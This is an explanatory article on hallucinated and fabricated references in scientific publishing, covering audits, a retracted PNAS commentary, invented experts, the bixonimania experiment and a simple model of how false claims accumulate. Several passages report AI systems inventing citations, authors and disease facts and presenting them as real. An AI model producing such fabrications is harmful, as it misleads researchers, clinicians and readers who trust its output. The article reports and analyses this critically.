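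Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused the fabricated references. The possible causes they mention are careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. In the worst example, an article on surgery in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which suggests carelessness more than fraud in most cases.

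At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. That share may fall, because some had been out for only a few weeks and most investigations take longer. Recent publication does not explain the lack of action on papers from 2023 and 2024.

### The retracted *PNAS* commentary

On 6 July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. Two researchers at Israeli universities had published it just over nine months earlier. According to the journal's account, as given by Li and Mei, the researchers used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn PubMed identifiers for the works they wanted to cite into formatted references, and did not check the result before submitting it. Most of the dozen or so references in the published commentary do not appear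 in public databases.

The authors began with identifiers, so the works they meant to cite presumably existed. Converting those identifiers into full references looks like a clerical task, but it introduced the error. The digits of a PubMed identifier do not indicate the paper's title or authors, so a language model that does not look the number up has to guess them. Searching PubMed for the number returns the correct record.

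The *Lancet* audit would probably not have counted references like these. The authors' references had identifiers, but the invented titles that replaced those references matched no PubMed record, so a publisher's software would normally have had no identifier to attach.

*PNAS* retracted the commentary both for its references and because the authors had used AI to make a figure, which the journal's rules forbid. It is therefore unclear whether the journal would have retracted it for the references alone.

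Topaz had a similar experience, telling CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish a paper inserted a false citation, which got through several layers of review before one editor noticed it. In another case, an author asked ChatGPT to check a reference list for mistakes, and the published paper still cited an article that did not exist. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* reports that the invented article was attributed to the site's co-founder, Ivan Oransky. None of these authors had asked a model to find evidence, so advice not to use AI for literature searches would not have prevented their errors.

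### How an invented reference gains support

Authors often copy references from earlier papers without opening the cited works. When they copy an invented reference, the nonexistent work gains a second citation. Google Scholar creates entries marked "[CITATION]" for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so someone who looks up the invented title may find an entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists.

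Fabricated references predate chatbots. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) traces a nonexistent work credited to two real education researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021. If those dates are right, an ordinary mistake is a more likely source than a language model.

Language models have added to the number of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references that match no real publication but already appear on Google Scholar as cited works has risen steeply since 2024. Copying may not explain every case, because the same model could give two authors the same invented reference. The final step of the audit's search accepts a title that several papers cite, so the audit may miss the invented references that have spread most widely.

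Review articles are a particular concern because doctors and other researchers use them as summaries of the evidence. Topaz and colleagues found that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in reviews than in other papers. Tay points out in a separate article that repeated summaries of one unreliable paper can make it part of a field's apparent consensus.

*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identifies 17 reviews, out of a set of 299, that each cited paper-mill articles at least three times. One of the 17 is cited in a US federal rule of January 2023, which added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. It would take a close reading of that review to find out whether the decision depended on the paper-mill articles.

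### Invented authors with real identifiers

Models invent people as well as papers, and they tend to reuse the same names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts, using 30 prompts of each type. When asked for a single expert, one 2025 version of Claude named "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named "Aris Thorne" in 93%. When asked for two experts, the same Claude version paired Vasquez with "Marcus Chen" in 23% of its answers. Newer Claude models used these names much less often.

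The prompts asked for fiction, so these answers were not confabulations, but the same names also appear as authors of supposedly real research. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a public research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journals that do not exist. They found 1,655 papers attributed to those journals, each with a genuine DOI. The papers list publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but nearly all received their DOIs in March and April 2026, according to the registry's timestamps. "Elena Vasquez" was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search did not use that name.

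Someone must have uploaded these records deliberately, probably with a program, at about 25 a day. They show that a working DOI is weak evidence for a reference, because it confirms that a record exists but not that the journal, author or date is real. Any index that collects DOI records automatically could include these records. It is less clear whether researchers rely on them. Brzozowski and Chung examined a ResearchGate profile that listed 35 papers on unrelated subjects, several with invented co-authors, and none of the 35 had been cited.

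### Bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up an illness called bixonimania to test how far an invention could spread. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. The preprints contained obvious clues that the illness was fake, including a note of thanks to Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and a statement that the research was made up.

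Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that Microsoft Copilot described bixonimania as a rare condition on 13 April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and the search tool Perplexity gave a figure for how common it was. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had expected the preprints to have little influence.

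A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* also cited the fake preprints about bixonimania, the invented condition, and passed peer review. According to aicentral, Osmanovic Thunström attributes this to authors who let AI tools compile their citations without checking them. The paper was retracted only after *Nature* asked about it. A viral post later claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but that number was OpenAI's estimate of all daily health questions to ChatGPT.

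Most of the chatbots' answers repeated false information from their sources, so they were not confabulations in the sense used here. aicentral attributes the answers to training on the preprints, but live web search is at least as likely an explanation for those that came within weeks, since developers usually take months to train and release a model. The remedy depends on the cause, because a search tool can stop repeating a claim once the page disappears, while a trained model may repeat it until the developer replaces the model.

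### Training on polluted text

Many developers train language models on the same open-access papers that the two audits examined. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models could learn today's invented references. Topaz told Lin that this feedback loop is his greatest worry for the next few years, though neither team measured it.

The size of the effect probably depends on how often an invented reference is repeated. At a fabrication rate of 0.27%, real references in PubMed Central outnumber invented ones by about 370 to 1. Models are also poor at reproducing details they have seen only once, such as an invented reference that appears in a single paper. But if many papers have copied the reference, a model could learn it as firmly as a real one, which would make the error systematic.

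In the image experiment by Aithal and colleagues, each new model learned only from the output of earlier ones. Most scientific text still describes real work, so the experiment is a poor guide to how fast such a process would happen there.

Newer models may also invent fewer references. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") reports a Stanford study that found the latest models almost never invent references. Older and free models are less reliable. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models, and newer models also cited more cases per document.

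Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while freer instructions more often led to claims with no support.

The audits cannot yet show whether the latest models have helped. Topaz estimates that a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of mid-2025.

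### What publishers and arXiv do

Some publishers now check references before peer review. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they use automated tools and had found no invented references in their published papers, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they also have tools, according to Li and Mei. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with suspicious references to their authors and usually rejects those in which more than a small proportion of the references are suspicious. PLOS was still exploring its options.

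These statements describe policy but do not measure its effect. The *Science* statement comes closest to doing so, but finding no invented references is informative only if the tool would have detected any that were present. A publisher could test the tool by adding invented references to real reference lists, then counting how many of them it catches and how many real references it rejects.

arXiv's moderators use automated screening tools, and the share of manuscripts they reject has risen rapidly since late 2022, according to Zhao and colleagues. The estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past moderation covers submissions only up to August 2025. A repeat of the audit on later submissions could show whether that share has changed.

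Editors also disagree about what to do with a published paper that has a hallucinated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that any such paper should be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything they publish. Topaz, and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health, would reserve retraction for cases where the reference matters to the conclusions. Retracting every affected paper would give authors a strong reason to check their references, but it would also remove sound results over incidental mistakes. That could happen often, since most affected papers have only one or two invented references.

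Correcting a paper does not automatically notify the people it falsely cited. In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars whom the journal had falsely cited. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that one of them, Sarah Richardson, was surprised to hear from an editor about it. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to screen everything they have already published. Topaz told Lin that this will be the hardest of their proposals to implement, because checking millions of papers will be very costly and no institution is willing to take full responsibility for it.

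## How to assess the accumulated risk

To decide how much to spend on checking old papers, publishers need a rough estimate of the harm that undetected errors cause. The audits of invented references count one type of error but do not measure harm. Accumulated risk is the expected harm from all undetected false claims now in the scientific infrastructure, including harm from work that depends on them. Scientific infrastructure here means the preprint servers, journals, indexes, databases, reviews and training data that other research builds on.

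### Error rate, stock and harm

Accumulated risk differs from both the error rate (the share of claims that are false) and the stock (the number of false claims that nobody has detected). Suppose one archive holds a million claims from conference abstracts, of which 0.5% are false, and another holds 10,000 drug doses, of which 5% are false. The dose archive has ten times the error rate but contains 500 false claims, compared with 5,000 in the other. If few people read the abstracts and hospitals use the doses every day, the 500 wrong doses will probably do far more harm.

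The expected harm from one claim can be estimated as the chance that it is false, times the number of decisions that will rely on it, times the average loss when such a decision goes wrong. A claim with a 2% chance of being false that guides 500 decisions, each costing $1,000 if the claim is wrong, has an expected harm of $10,000. The accumulated risk is the sum over all claims, provided that nobody counts the same loss twice when a decision relies on several claims. An invented reference attached to a true and unimportant sentence adds one to the number of errors but almost nothing to the expected harm.

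### A simple model of the stock

The following model is only an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers, not measurements:

S(t+1) = (1 − c + r)·S(t) + N·p·m

- S(t) is the stock of undetected false claims at the start of year t.
- N is the number of new claims that authors submit in a year.
- p is the share of new claims that are false.
- m is the share of false claims that checkers miss.
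- c is the share of the stock that people correct each year.
- r is the rate at which copying adds to the stock. At 5%, every 100 false claims produce five more a year.

Suppose N is 100,000, p is 2%, m is 0.3, c is 10% and r is 5%. Each year, 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 600 new false claims get through. Correction removes 10% of the existing stock each year and copying adds 5%, for a net loss of 5%. The stock levels off at 12,000, where that loss equals the 600 new claims. In general, it levels off at N·p·m/(c − r).

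An archive that starts with no false claims has about 4,800 after ten years and takes nearly 14 years to reach half its final count. A low count in a young archive is therefore weak evidence that the yearly inflow of false claims is safe.

| Change to the example | New false claims per year | Stock after 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 4,800 | 12,000 |
| Halve the false share, to 1% | 300 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
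| Double the correction rate, to 20% | 600 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Halve the copying rate, to 2.5% | 600 | 4,300 | 8,000 |
| Double the number of new claims | 1,200 | 9,600 | 24,000 |
| Raise the copying rate to 10% | 600 | 6,000 | None: the stock grows by 600 every year |

For the first 20 years, halving p leaves fewer false claims in a new archive than doubling c does. For an archive that already holds 12,000 false claims, doubling c works better from the first year because it also removes old errors. If r equals c, the number of false claims never levels off, and if r exceeds c, that number grows faster each year.

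*Phantom Evidence* derives a similar model from Little's law, a result from the study of queues. Under this law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. If people correct 10% of false claims a year and nobody copies any, a false claim lasts ten years on average, and 600 new ones a year produce a stock of 6,000. If people also copy 5% of false claims a year, the stock doubles to 12,000.

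The version in *Phantom Evidence* also multiplies by how much each finding leads readers to overestimate the evidence. It allows for "zombie findings" that nobody ever tests. The simpler model leaves these out because it gives every false claim the same chance of correction. If nobody examines a tenth of the new false claims, 60 more accumulate each year, without limit.

Biologists were modelling how copied errors spread long before chatbots became common. They often infer a protein's function from similar proteins in a database, and later users may copy that inference even if it is wrong. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) uses probability theory to study how such "chains of misannotation" affect the quality of databases that draw on one another.

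### How errors compound when work relies on them

Suppose a conclusion depends on 50 premises all being true, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that all 50 are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the chance that at least one is false is 39.5%. To keep that chance below 5%, each premise's chance of being false would have to be about 0.1%.

Premises often share errors, for example because they come from the same database or language model. Sharing changes how the errors cluster but not the average number of false premises, which is 50 × 1% = 0.5 in every row of the table.

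| How the 50 premises fail | At least one false | Ten or more false |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39.5% | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| In five groups of ten that fail together | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| All together | 1% | 1% |

At a given average error rate, clustered errors make it more likely that all of a conclusion's premises are sound, which helps if the conclusion needs every one of them. But clustering also makes many errors at once more likely, which is worse for a conclusion that could withstand a few. A review that averages 50 studies might still be about right if two were wrong, but not if all 50 used the same faulty measurement. Readers therefore cannot judge how likely a large failure is from the average error rate alone.

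Repeated results can also look more independent than they are. *Phantom Evidence* applies the formula for effective votes to positive findings and calculates that 1,000 results with a correlation of 0.1 between them carry no more evidence than about ten independent ones. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim as evidence and the claim later reappears as a confirmation. A reader who counts the two papers separately would double the apparent evidence, although nobody has run a second experiment.

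### How to estimate the inputs

The most direct method is to draw published claims at random and test each one with an external check. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 claims would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so an auditor who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims with no errors. If the auditor finds six errors among the 300, the best estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

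These figures assume that the check catches every false claim. If it catches only 60%, 300 clean results put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.7%. The figures also assume that the claims are independent. Three hundred claims from ten papers are weaker evidence than one claim from each of 300 papers, because careless authors tend to make several mistakes.

An audit of published claims estimates how many false ones are added each year, but it does not separate p from m. To measure m, researchers can plant several kinds of errors, as in the earlier tests of AI reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses 145 planted errors, including numbers in an abstract that contradict a table, reversed conclusions, and exaggerated claims, such as "performs comparably" changed to "consistently surpasses".

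In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged 4.66 possible mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

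These figures give an estimated true average of about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. The estimate is rough because real mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones, and because the 316 flags came only from papers in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake.

Planted errors can even help to estimate how many errors a database already contains. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, studied a database that labels proteins and genes with their functions:

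1. They matched each sequence with a similar one and calculated what share of the second sequence's labels also appeared on the first.
2. They added wrong labels at known rates and measured how quickly that share fell.
3. They estimated what the share would be if none of the labels were wrong.
4. They extended the line from step 2 back to that level to find the existing error rate.

In one part of the data, the share was 76.0% and fell by 0.71 percentage points for every point of added error. Jones and colleagues estimated that the share would be 88.2% without errors. Dividing the gap of 12.2 points by 0.71 gives an existing error rate of about 17%. Overall, they estimated error rates of 49% for labels that curators had inferred from similar sequences and 13% to 18% for labels based on other evidence. Step 3 is the weak point because nobody has an error-free database. They estimated the error-free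 share in two ways, both of which required large simplifying assumptions.

To estimate how widely a claim has been copied and how much harm it could cause, researchers need a dependence map that records which papers, databases and products use it. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) describe such a map for genetic data in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*. Each record is a point, and links show whether one record produced another, supplied its labels or resembles it. A new DNA sequence in GenBank, a large public archive, can lead to protein records in three other databases, and curators may use any of these to label later sequences.

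The map also shows why correction is slow. Someone who finds a wrong label may have to fix it in many records across several databases, but in GenBank only the original submitter can correct an entry. Often no record states where the label came from. In one case that Jones and colleagues cite, a wrong protein name spread from a single database to GenBank and at least two others.

Time to correction gives some information about c. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* also covers a study of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. When editors had added a citation before the retraction, the median time to correct it was 3.68 years. At a constant rate, editors would correct about 17% of the remaining citations each year. But journals had already announced these errors, so the rate for unannounced errors is probably much lower.

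### Which inputs are measurements and which are guesses

| Input | Value in the example | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims (N) | 100,000 | Indexes count papers and references, but not the claims in them | Partly measured |
| False share (p) | 2% | Audits of references, databases and some papers | Measured for a few kinds of claim |
| Share missed (m) | 0.3 | 79% of invented references passed arXiv's moderation; a GPT-5 checker missed 40% of planted errors | Measured for a few kinds of claim |
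| Correction rate (c) | 10% | Delays in correcting errors that someone had already noticed | Guess |
| Copying rate (r) | 5% | Examples of copied errors, without a yearly rate | Guess |

For invented references, m (the share of false claims that get through) is clearly higher than 0.3. If m were 0.8, the final stock in the example would be 32,000 instead of 12,000.

The guesses matter even more, because the final level depends on the difference between c and r. The stock levels off at 7,500 with c at 12% and r at 4%, but at 30,000 with c at 8% and r at 6%. Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in as many as 16 papers, which suggests that copying happens, though that figure is a maximum rather than an average.

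Routine copying by people and simple programs increased labelling errors in protein databases years before language models. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* summarises a study of 37 enzyme families, in which about 40% of the sequences that researchers submitted in 2005 had wrong labels, compared with none in 1993. Most of the wrong labels named a related enzyme family, so the general function was right. The original study, *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, notes that its families were probably harder to label than most.

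Nobody has measured the last part of the calculation, the average loss when someone relies on a false scientific claim, so nobody can yet give a defensible figure for the accumulated risk across science as a whole. An estimate for one database with a known set of users is more realistic.

### Human error before language models

The risk from AI is the increase in errors over what people would have made anyway, and people make many. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical papers with the sources they cited. The statements dated from 1984 to 2022, so almost all predate ChatGPT.

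An estimated 16.9% of the statements misrepresented their source in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of these errors were serious. One paper, for example, stated that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. In a minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate had not improved in four decades. It varied widely between studies, so 16.9% is a poor guide to the error rate in any one journal.

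Other reviews give similar figures, including one cited in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) that put the rate at 14.5%. Simple mistakes in reference details, such as a misspelled name, are more common. Studies cited in *CheckIfExist* (2026) found at least one such mistake in 25% to 54% of references.

The 8.0% rate of serious misquotations is about 30 times the 0.27% rate of invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025. Anyone trying to reduce the total number of false claims about sources should therefore worry at least as much about misdescribed real papers as about invented ones. Language models may be making misdescription worse. Wu and colleagues found that 30% of statements by the older model GPT-4o were unsupported, roughly twice the human rate, although the studies used different standards.

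Published calculations also contained errors before chatbots. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.1 mistakes per paper at the AI conference ICLR in 2018 and 5.2 in 2025. At NeurIPS, another AI conference, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The NeurIPS increase remained when the team checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices do not fully explain it. But the study cannot separate the effects of AI tools from those of hurried authors or more complicated papers.

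Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, but human reviewers judged that 86 could change a result or mislead a typical reader. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

The added risk matters even though humans also make errors. In the model, doubling the number of papers doubles the final stock even if AI-assisted papers are as accurate as others.

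### Cheap writing and costly checking

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that volume is the central problem. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work. That effort discouraged many people from submitting poor papers, which kept submissions at a level peer review could handle. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing papers but has not reduced the work of checking them as much, so unreliable papers can arrive faster than reviewers can remove them. Ma calls the result "epistemic pollution".

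Suppose the reviewers in a field can spend 10,000 hours a year and a careful check takes ten hours, so they can check 1,000 papers. If authors submit 4,000, the reviewers must either spend only two and a half hours on each paper or leave 3,000 unchecked. More papers therefore raise both N and m. If both double in the stock model, the final level quadruples from 12,000 to 48,000.

There are signs of this pressure. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for 2026, according to Bianchi and colleagues. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not passed peer review. The growth of AI as a field explains part of the rise in submissions, so the submission figures do not isolate the effect of AI making papers easier to write.

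Ma's remedy is for authors to submit a "blueprint" with each paper. This is a diagram whose points are claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose links show which of them support or contradict others. Reviewers and later readers of an ordinary paper each have to work out which evidence supports which claim. With a blueprint, a reviewer can examine one claim and its evidence without reconstructing the whole argument, or attach an objection that the author then has to answer.

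The idea for blueprint software comes from mathematics, where a similar tool let many people, including non-experts, work on separate parts of a long Lean proof. Blueprint software can find only structural faults, such as circular support or a claim marked "supported" with nothing supporting it. Unlike Lean, it cannot check whether each part is correct.

A blueprint of Kosmos's study of cooled mice could have helped a reviewer see quickly that the conclusion went beyond the data. But a blueprint would not reveal a false measurement, and a language model can produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Ma acknowledges these limits, and also that blueprints might create more work for authors without saving reviewers any. Ma has built a prototype, but nobody has tested whether blueprints save time or help reviewers find more errors.

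### Whether better models will also check better

One reply to Ma is that AI will make checking easier too, and evidence for this is growing. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and check papers. To test it, its developers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper and widened some claims beyond their evidence, such as by extending a result from one dataset to two. The checking agents found every planted error in all three runs. They raised no false alarms about the unaltered citations and only two about the unaltered claims. The test was small and run by the system's own developers, but it covered a kind of error that earlier systems often missed.

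Ma gives two answers. First, people who profit from the number of papers they publish can keep using unreliable tools, however good the best models become. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but someone has to check each one separately.

The second answer is weak for errors that a careful reader can find, because a publisher can scale up a checking program as easily as a paper mill can scale up a writing program. Ma also relies on tests from 2025 in which models found few errors, and newer models have done considerably better. Checking programs could also work through the old literature, which would raise c. Bianchi and colleagues' system proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

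The first answer is stronger, because a paper mill can use the same checkers. It can run a fake paper through them and correct everything they flag, until the invented data are the only problem left. No program that only reads the paper can tell well-made invented data from real data. That requires the original records or a new experiment, and better language models do not shorten the time an experiment on mice takes. Better models will therefore probably reduce errors of citation, calculation and logic much more than false reports of what happened in a laboratory.

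### Whether science corrects itself

Another reply is that science has always contained errors and corrects the ones that matter. If many researchers build on a false claim, some of their experiments should fail and lead them back to it. The false claims that researchers rely on most would then be corrected fastest, and the harm could stay small even while the stock of false claims grew.

Self-correction is plausible for claims that later experiments test directly. It works less well for statements that people only repeat, such as a misquoted finding in an introduction, because no experiment fails when they are wrong. The rate of misquotation in medicine has stayed level for about 40 years, which suggests that self-correction has had little effect on such errors.

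Journals also make small corrections difficult. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) points out that there is no normal way to update a published paper. The journal can retract it, which harms the authors' reputation, or publish a short correction that later readers may miss. Authors therefore have a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. Programmers, by contrast, routinely publish new versions with a list of changes.

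Retraction counts cannot establish how much risk has accumulated. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counts 6,844 retraction notices issued in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024. The fall may reflect mass retractions in 2024 and gaps in the data. Even a complete count would not show what share of the papers that deserve retraction have been retracted, because nobody knows how many such papers there are.

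*Phantom Evidence* argues that AI speeds up the production of apparent discoveries more than it speeds up independent tests, which need new data and separate teams. If this is right, science's past record of self-correction is a poor guide to the current risk, because it comes from a period when both were done at human speed. The argument has not been tested against data, and it assumes that false impressions fade at a constant rate, which the paper acknowledges is only the simplest choice.

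### Methods from engineering, insurance and NIST

Safety engineers use fault trees to analyze systems whose parts can fail together. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A conclusion that needs all its premises fails if any one of them is false, while a conclusion supported by three separate lines of evidence, each sufficient alone, fails only if all three do. Drawing the tree shows which claims most need checking, and a blueprint would supply much of the information needed to draw it.

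Engineers also estimate "common-cause" failures, such as a flood that disables a pump and its backup. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in a million uses. If a tenth of the failures affect both pumps, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses, which is 100 times as often. The same calculation applies to two AI checkers, but the share of common failures is harder to estimate because models change every few months, whereas engineers have decades of records on pumps.

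Insurers multiply how often losses occur by how large they are, as in the calculation of harm described above, but they also distinguish between risks with the same average. A thousand losses of $1,000 every year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million both cost $1 million a year on average, but only the second can bankrupt a small insurer. An error in a database that a whole field uses resembles the second risk. Since accumulated risk is an average, an assessment should report the chance of a very large failure separately.

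Insurers price risk using records of past losses, but nobody keeps such records for false scientific claims. A first step would be to record what each retracted paper influenced, including patents, treatment guidelines and later trials.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* helps organise this work but does not provide a way to calculate risk. It groups the tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For a journal or database, governing could mean naming someone responsible for errors after publication, and mapping could mean recording who uses its claims. Random audits and planted errors would fall under measuring, and corrections under managing. At least within one publisher, these steps would address Topaz's complaint that no institution takes full responsibility for old papers. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, so each organisation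 has to choose its own. That level should be much lower for a database of drug doses than for an archive of conference abstracts.
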